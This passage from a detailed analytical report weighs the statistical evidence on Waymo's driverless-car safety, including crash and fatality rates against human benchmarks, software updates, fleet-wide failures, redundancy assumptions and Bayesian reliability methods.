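| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The largest reduction is therefore based on three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Luck can't explain a gap between 3 and 58, but the size of the reduction is uncertain, and results for single cities can be very weak evidence. Waymo's site shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two on average over the same distance. With that average, they would have had none about 15% of the time.

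The count of three may also be incomplete. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report classifies it that way, and lists the severity as "unknown" until it obtains the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal filing about a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver was seriously injured. The count may not include this crash.

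Waymo has filed more such reports since June. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in Los Angeles in which another driver hit a pedestrian and then a Waymo. Speeding cars also hit Waymos in Los Angeles in September and Atlanta in October. If police class all four crashes as serious and there were no others, the total by the end of October would be seven. Assuming Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles a week after June, human drivers would have had about 73, so the reduction would be about 90%.

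The benefit varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes, and in most crashes of this type another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo.

### The insurance institute's study

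The main outside check is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the event did not qualify as a crash.

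The three researchers judged whether people would have reported each of 372 driverless Waymo crashes to the police. At least two had to agree, and they discussed any case where they didn't until they reached agreement. They counted 64 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. The cars had driven about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

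| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is of almost no use, because two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times it. San Francisco has more data, but its interval still runs from 4% to 58% below the human rate.

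Waymo's weak result in San Francisco probably has more to do with gaps in police records than with its driving. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that California's records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The IIHS figures fit this explanation, since 53% of police-reported human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 75% lower than the human rate, though it had only five such crashes there. The human rate also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city.

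The combined human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drove the most miles. Weighting each city by Waymo's mileage instead lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and reduces Waymo's advantage only slightly, to 67%.

The result depends much more on which crashes the researchers counted. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate. But many of these were bumps that people wouldn't report, and Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. Across all companies, they found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged unreportable. Adding that share of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human rate.

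### Why the two sets of figures differ

The IIHS figure of 68% covers all crashes that people would report to the police, most of which injure nobody. Waymo's main figures are 82% for crashes with injuries and 95% for those with serious injuries. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. They also counted seven crashes in which it was unknown whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction would be 72%.

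The rates behind these percentages differ widely, though. Waymo gives its own rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate as 3.77, while the IIHS figures are 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo counts every crash in which somebody alleges an injury, but the researchers usually left out cases where a person complained of pain and then drove away. For the human rate, Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive, while the researchers used unadjusted police counts for whole urban areas.

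Waymo's method therefore gives rates about two and a half times as high for both the machine and the human drivers, so the percentage reduction is nearly the same. This agreement is good evidence that neither set of adjustments created the result. It can't rule out errors in Waymo's crash reports and mileage, which both methods use.

Both studies count crashes regardless of fault. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car was the likely or possible main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reached a similar conclusion from 45 crash reports filed in 2025. But these judgements depend on descriptions that the company wrote. Jang found 26 crashes in which contact-point data showed that an automated car had hit the other party, but a language model classified only seven of them that way from the descriptions.

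A car can also cause a crash without being blamed for it, for example by braking so abruptly that the driver behind can't stop. If Waymo's cars did this often, other drivers should hit them more often than they hit each other. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars 40% less often, although with 13 such crashes the data don't quite rule out a slightly higher rate.

### Deaths

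Driverless Waymo cars have been in at least three fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others. Shaban reported for NBC that this was the first fatal collision in the US involving a car with no one in the driver's seat. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company. Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and drove off (Boing Boing, 2025).

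The third crash was in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's published data. In *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, Alvarez (2026) describes an SUV throwing a pedestrian about 30 feet into the side of an empty Waymo that had slowed to 5 mph. None of these accounts blames the Waymo.

With these deaths, 275 million miles is no longer enough. Excluding freeways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

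At that rate, human drivers would average about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo had at least two, and human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it, so the company is right to say that it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately.

The estimate of six expected fatal crashes may be too high, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes kill fewer people. At the national rate of 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the expected number would be 4.6, and human drivers would have two or fewer about 16% of the time.

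With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 286 million miles to show at 95% confidence that its rate is below the IIHS benchmark. Its cars had probably driven that far by late July. But choosing to stop counting at a favourable moment would make the true confidence lower than 95%, and the Dallas crash came soon afterwards. With three fatal crashes, the requirement rises to about 350 million miles, although a test that counted the Dallas crash should also count the miles driven in Dallas.

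Another approach is to count only the fatal crashes that Waymo's cars caused, of which none are known. American drivers have about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If one driver caused each crash, human drivers would cause about three over Waymo's mileage, and they would cause none only about 5% of the time. This looks better for Waymo, but the true human figure is below three because in some fatal crashes a pedestrian or nobody is at fault. Deciding who caused a crash also takes more judgement than counting crashes.

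The low rate of serious crashes doesn't establish a low rate of fatal ones either. The two fatal crashes before July appear to meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they are probably two of its three serious crashes. The benchmarks suggest that only about one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal. With only three crashes, we can't conclude that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly or assume that the human ratio applies.

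Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. When its software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided every collision, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This suggests that the software would avoid many deadly human mistakes. The reconstructions can't show fatal mistakes that only the software would make, because human drivers started every crash in the sample.

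Waymo's record also doesn't show that its cars meet the EU's criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. At 25 mph, 271.3 million miles is about 10.9 million hours. Two deaths in that time give a 95% upper bound of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly six times the criterion. A fleet exactly at the criterion would average about one death in that time, so Waymo's cars may well meet it. Showing this would take at least 750 million miles at that speed.

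### Is the comparison fair?

Quartz (2026) reports criticisms of Waymo's evidence: the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, there have been few severe crashes, and most of the data come from the company itself. The comparison also excludes freeway driving for both Waymo and human drivers, so the results apply only to surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Driverless freeway testing in Dallas had not begun as of August 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo's main cities also get very little snow.

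Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, and 31 of its 64 cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, which suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. A rough correction multiplies Waymo's injury crashes by 44/28, the ratio of Jang's injury share for occupied driverless cars to the share for all driverless cars. This reduces the advantage from 82% to about 72%.

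Nobody outside Waymo has confirmed its mileage, and federal rules don't require companies to report it. But Waymo would need to have overstated its miles more than threefold to erase its advantage in the IIHS study, and more than fivefold to erase the advantage in its own injury figures. Crashes could also go unreported, but companies must report them to NHTSA, which can investigate them and took action against Cruise for failing to report a pedestrian crash fully. Waymo would find it hard to hide many serious crashes, since other drivers, hospitals and the police would usually know about them.

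Waymo's cars can also request information or advice from a person elsewhere, which NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, calls remote assistance. Waymo uses it in difficult or unusual situations, and says that an independent audit found its programme in line with industry best practice. The crash record includes any effect of this help, so it is a fair measure of the service. A company that used the same software with fewer or less capable assistants might have more crashes.

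Some harm never appears in crash statistics. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes an empty Waymo that blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion until a deputy constable got in and drove it away. If a delay like this caused a death, Waymo's figures wouldn't include it unless the car was also in a collision.

### Insurance claims and other operators

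Insurance claims are useful because claimants have a reason to report damage and injuries. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

The later study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features than older ones. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of its advantage. Liability claims reflect fault more closely than crash counts do, because they seek payment from the party held responsible. But Waymo helped write both studies, and the 25 million miles studied are less than a tenth of the distance its cars have now driven.

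Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including some with a person supervising. Zoox may have had fewer crashes because it is safer or because it drove less.

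Crash reports can still show which kinds of crash are more or less common for each company, but this has become harder since federal rules changed in June 2025. If a crash injures nobody and causes less than $1,000 of damage, a company now generally has to report it only if its car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Minor crashes in which someone else hits the automated car are therefore missing from the data, so these cars may seem to be at fault more often even if their driving hasn't changed. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised miles, so that outsiders can calculate crash rates.

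## Does a demonstrated rate still hold when the system or its surroundings change?

Waymo's crash record reflects the software its cars were running and the streets and weather they drove in. The record can predict future crashes only if these stay much the same, but Waymo regularly releases new software and opens in new cities.

To see how surroundings affect a failure rate, divide driving into conditions such as dry roads, floods and roadworks. If wᵢ is the share of miles driven in condition i and pᵢ is the failure rate per mile in that condition, the overall rate is

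λ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Suppose a car fails once in 10 million miles on ordinary roads but once in 10,000 miles on flooded ones. If 0.1% of its miles are on flooded roads, the overall rate is

0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per mile,

so half of the failures come from a thousandth of the driving. In a town where 1% of the miles are on flooded roads, the rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per mile.

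That is five and a half times as high, with exactly the same software.

A clean test record doesn't rule out an increase like this. After 15 million miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per mile. But a tester who doesn't know which conditions are dangerous has to allow for all of the risk coming from the condition that is about to become more common. The bound must therefore be multiplied by the largest factor by which any condition's share of the driving grows, which is ten in this example. If the new surroundings include a condition that never came up in the test, the record gives no bound.

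Waymo's comparison with human driving excludes freeways, where its cars have had trouble. In an earlier 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles, NHTSA warned that the software might drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November after three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and it also restricted its freeway driving in other states. These events are consistent with Waymo's low crash rate on city streets, but no one could have detected the freeway problem from that rate.

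### A controller outside its training conditions

Learned controllers can be very sensitive to changes in conditions. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tested a controller that performs J-turns, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Its developers had refined it on dry asphalt from a single starting state, and it succeeded 90.11% of the time in those conditions.

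The new test consisted of 1,152 simulated trials, one for every combination of six settings, including the weather and how long the car waited before starting. The controller completed the turn in 215 trials, or 18.7%. In 20 of those the car was still spinning or sliding at the end, so 16.9% of all trials passed.

The 18.7% does not estimate how often the controller would succeed on real roads. The test gave fog as much weight as clear weather, and it also varied two of the controller's own settings, which determine when it starts to turn and when it straightens up. Six of the 12 combinations of these settings never passed.

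The best combination passed 56.2% of its trials. A quarter of those trials began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene, probably before its suspension had settled, and all of these failed. Without them, the best combination would have passed 75%. Even then, the controller failed about two and a half times as often as in its training conditions, though the new test was also slightly stricter.

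The effect of each condition was also hard to predict. Rain made the road most slippery, but the controller passed 22.6% of the trials in rain, compared with 20.1% in clear weather and only 4.9% in fog. The cars in the fog trials were already rolling slowly at the start, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fog or the rolling start caused the failures.

### Does every update restart the count?

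Strictly speaking, every update restarts the count, because it can change the failure rate in any condition.

In August 2025, a Waymo software update made an existing feature fail in a new way. The feature had long kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, even though the fleet had passed 100 million miles that July.

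Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, but they continued to do so. In January 2026, a car stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to check whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove on, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

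Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after the fix. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and about a year has passed since then. But fixing one cause of a failure doesn't rule out others.

Waymo combines all its software versions in its published crash rates. It says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles already make up a larger share of the total. It adds that safety researchers often combine different manufacturers' versions of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo uses separate tests and acceptance criteria to decide whether a new release is safe.

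These are good reasons for pooling to measure how Waymo has affected road safety so far. It is harder to show that the current release is equally safe. Suppose a release drives 4 million miles a week for eight weeks, or 32 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of serious crashes is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, it would need to drive about 14 million miles without one, so eight weeks could be enough. Using the benchmark from the IIHS study, showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or 34 weeks. Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then.

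### How much evidence can carry over?

Engineers sometimes argue that existing software is "proven in use", meaning that its operating record is long enough to support a claim about a new application. IEC 61508 includes guidance on the statistics for such claims. One condition for using them is that the inputs have the same distribution in the old and new uses, which Ladkin argues is very hard to meet.

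Ladkin considers an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice what a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour needs at 99% confidence. Because the system keeps information in memory while it runs, each run from start-up to shutdown has to count as one trial. The same sequence of inputs will almost never recur, so Ladkin doubts that anyone could show that future use will match past use. A reactor protection system that resets after each demand fits the statistical model much better.

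Ladkin's requirement that the same inputs recur seems too strict. A driving record can be informative without containing every future journey, just as a poll can predict an election without interviewing every voter. But the sampled journeys have to come from the same population as the journeys being predicted, which is not the case when a record from Phoenix is used to predict driving in Boston.

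A weaker requirement is that the new situation be no worse than the old one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a conservative Bayesian method, published in 2020, that uses evidence of this to carry over part of an earlier record, either to a replacement system or to an old system in a new environment. The result depends on how strong that evidence is, and the school-bus release showed that an update can be worse in a way its developers didn't foresee.

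Insurers have long faced a similar problem when they set prices for customers with short records. Their solution, called credibility weighting, combines a customer's own record with the average for a larger group. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies it to Waymo's cities:

estimated rate = Z × (city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (average rate), where Z = E / (E + K).

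E is the number of miles driven in the city. K is larger when chance causes most of the variation in the data, and smaller when the cities really differ. The study uses 648 crashes of any severity over about 116 million miles, and its weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. A city's own record therefore counts for half of the estimate once the fleet has driven about 56 million miles there.

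| City | Miles (millions) | Own crashes per million miles | Weight Z | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Jang's fuller model relies most on data from cities with similar roads, populations and crash histories when it predicts the rate for a city with no record. These predictions are very uncertain. For Miami, the predicted median is 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 11.3. After a first million miles there, the median would fall to 0.30 with no crashes or rise to 2.13 with three.

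The median for Miami is also much lower than the rate in any of the four existing cities, apparently because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version named in about 99% of the crash reports, that effect multiplies the rate by about six, so including it would raise the median for Miami to about 4.

When Jang predicted each city from the other three, models that allowed cities to differ did far better than one that assumed a single rate for all of them. Adding a measure of similarity between cities didn't improve on simpler versions of the model, though a simulation suggested that detecting any benefit would take about 12 cities. Public data distinguish only three software versions, too few to show how much evidence should carry over from one release to the next.

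Credibility weighting is reasonable for setting insurance prices, where errors in different cities can partly cancel out. It is less suitable for deciding whether a city is safe to enter, because the other cities' records make a city with an unusual hazard look safer than it is until it has had enough crashes of its own.

### A thousand copies of one design

If a thousand cars each drive for a thousand hours, they produce a million hours of evidence across many different streets, drivers and pedestrians. But if they all run the same policy, they test only one design, and every car can share the same defect. In the school-bus recall, NHTSA estimated that 100% of the 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect.

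A shared flaw can also survive many updates. In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over driving on flooded roads. According to NHTSA, the recall covered two generations of Waymo's system going back to March 2022. On 30 November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

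A common cause can make many copies of a system fail at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that so many requested confirmation at once that some waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. The company had to suspend its service in the area, although its procedure for dark lights had worked in smaller power cuts.

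Testing one car at a dark junction wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it depended on how many cars needed help at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could similarly freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire.

A larger fleet doesn't make events such as major power cuts appear in the record sooner. A year without a major power cut gives no evidence of how the cars would perform during one, whether the fleet has 1,000 cars or 10,000. However, the larger fleet would have ten times as many cars on the road when the power failed.

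### How quickly would anyone notice a worse rate?

Since no test covers every future condition, operators also need to watch for changes after deployment. How soon they can detect a change in an event's rate depends mainly on how common the event is. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to Jang, and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, so they averaged about 3.9 million miles a week over those six months.

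Suppose an update makes crashes more frequent, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a 1% chance of a false alarm. To detect a doubling, it has to wait long enough to expect 14 crashes at the old rate, and raise the alarm if there are 24 or more. It can detect a tenfold increase much sooner, after a period in which it would expect 0.43 crashes at the old rate, by raising the alarm if there are three or more.

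| Crashes | Per week at the old rate | Time to detect a doubling | Time to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 2.6 | 5 weeks | 1 day |
| Airbag deployed | 1.1 | 12 weeks | 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.04 | 6 years | 10 weeks |
| Fatal | 0.03 | 9 years | 15 weeks |

The last two rows are rough, because Waymo's record to June 2026 contains only three serious crashes and two fatal ones. The real delays would also be longer, because the calculation assumes a single check at the end of the period, and a company that checks every day needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. If fatal crashes became ten times as frequent, about four would happen on average before the check.

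Releasing an update to a tenth of the fleet first would reduce the harm a bad update could do each week, but detecting the problem would take ten times as long. A doubling of injury crashes would then take about a year to detect, and a tenfold rise about 11 days. Gradual release therefore protects well against very bad updates but poorly against those only slightly worse than the version they replace.

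Operators can detect some problems sooner by counting minor events, such as traffic violations. Waymo discovered the school-bus defect this way, after its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often. The first known case was on 22 September 2025, soon after the release went into wide use, and no collision resulted. But Waymo took eight weeks from that case to finish installing the fix, and the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

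Monitoring can also miss early cases. NHTSA opened its October 2025 investigation because of a single incident, but judged from the fleet's mileage that similar ones had probably happened before. Counting minor events can't reveal a flaw that has no minor effects, so such a flaw might go unnoticed until the first serious crash.

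## Can redundancy, prior evidence or verification replace testing?

Since testing alone can take tens of millions of hours, developers look for ways to claim a lower failure rate than their tests can demonstrate. They can combine several components that each fail more often than the whole system is allowed to, count evidence from before the test, or prove mathematically that some failures can't happen. These methods help, but they add assumptions that are hard to check.

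### Two channels and a shared cause

Take a car with two obstacle detectors, or channels, that each miss an obstacle with probability 10⁻⁴. The car brakes if either channel sees something, so it fails to brake only when both miss. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. But if 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that also blinds the other, the probability is

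0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is a hundred times worse. The shared causes now account for almost all the risk.

If two redundant channels failed independently, testing would take far fewer trials. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ directly with 95% confidence takes 300 million trials without a failure. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁴ for each channel takes about 37,000, even after raising the confidence for each to 97.5% so that the two together give 95%. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) sets out this calculation for neural networks and states that it applies only if they fail independently.

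Checking that the two channels fail independently takes as many trials as testing the combined system directly. The tester has to show that when one channel misses an obstacle, the other also misses it no more than about once in 10,000 times. By the rule of three, this takes 30,000 misses by the first channel, with the second detecting the obstacle each time. The first channel misses once in 10,000 trials, so the tester needs 300 million trials.

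Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about flight software. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so two independent versions would fail together at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing will most likely reveal none, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Experiments therefore can't establish independence at these rates, though they can disprove it. Butler and Finelli accept the assumption of independence for physical faults in computers with separate casings and power supplies, but reject it for design errors, which come from human reasoning.

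### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

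The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. The actual count was 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed.

Different programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Several forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that extra versions are useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed its result.

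Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They varied the model, coding tool and programming language, and 48 programs passed initial screening. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

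Voting still reduced failures about threefold, from an average of 387 failed tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been about 0.3, a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

Littlewood and Strigini expect failures to be correlated even when separate teams share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. If two pedestrian detectors fail only in fog, which makes up 1% of driving, and each misses 1% of pedestrians there, each has an overall miss probability of 10⁻⁴. Even if their misses within the fog are independent, both miss with probability 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, rather than the 10⁻⁸ that full independence would give. Failures of networks trained on similar data are probably even more correlated, because the same rare situations are missing from both training sets.

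### Mobileye's separate sensors

The assumption is more plausible when the channels use different physics. Mobileye has developed one driving system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The company expects to validate each channel with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

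*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives figures for a design with two redundant channels. If each channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which meets the goal of at most once in 10 million. But if 1% of the failures have a shared cause, both channels fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the goal allows.

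Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua allowed for some dependence between three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A subsystem can miss a danger or report one that isn't there, each with probability at most p. Any two make the same kind of mistake together with probability at most cp², where c is 1 if they are independent. The majority is then wrong with probability at most 6cp².

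With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, below their target of 10⁻⁹. They concluded that testing each subsystem on around 10⁵ examples could replace testing the whole system on 10⁹. But with p = 10⁻⁵, the bound meets the target only if c is below about 1.7. If 1% of the failures have a shared cause, c is about 1,000 and the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁷.

They argue that c is small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report ones that aren't there. This is a good reason to prefer different sensors to two networks that use the same camera, but it doesn't show that c is below 1.7, and they offer no measurement. Separate sensors also can't protect against errors in later stages of the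 system. Mobileye's two channels apply the same safety rules, so a mistake in those rules would affect both.

### Starting from what an assessor already believes

Bayesian statistics can combine road-test results with earlier evidence that a car is safe, but the usual calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has beliefs that detailed. Using a convenient curve to supply the missing detail adds assumptions that can determine the result when the test produces few or no failures.

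Strigini, Zhao, Littlewood and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable prior distribution consistent with them.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to automated vehicles. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and in the paper's example the developers aim for a rate a hundred times lower. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. The assessor wants to know how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

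The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A car just above the human rate is unacceptable, but it is more likely than any worse car to get through the test without a death. After n such miles, the odds that the car is acceptable are

(0.9 / 0.1) × exp(n(p − ε)),

where p is the human rate and ε is the goal. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the initial odds of 9 to 1 by 2.11. This gives

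n = ln(2.11) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles,

compared with 275 million in the RAND study. The table applies the same theorem to other prior beliefs, and to a test with one death.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

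An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about as many miles as RAND calculated, so only a stronger prior belief reduces the mileage. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road testing.

A single death sets the test back so far because the example also assumes that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After a death, the worst prior puts its 90% probability at that rate instead of at the goal. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts as strong evidence that the car misses the goal. Waymo's cars have been in at least three fatal crashes. If those crashes counted regardless of fault, a prior like this would not shorten Waymo's test.

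Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simulation, from the record of similar systems, and from verifying simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The record of similar systems is unlikely to be enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes, and with road tests alone, each of those eight cars would need about 27.5 billion miles without a death to confirm that it met the goal in this example.

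The method also shows how much of a record can carry over to a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe the new version meets the goal.

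### What a proof about a neural network covers

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, which no test can do. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a very large table. Researchers then compressed an early version of the table into 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and chooses among five outputs, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

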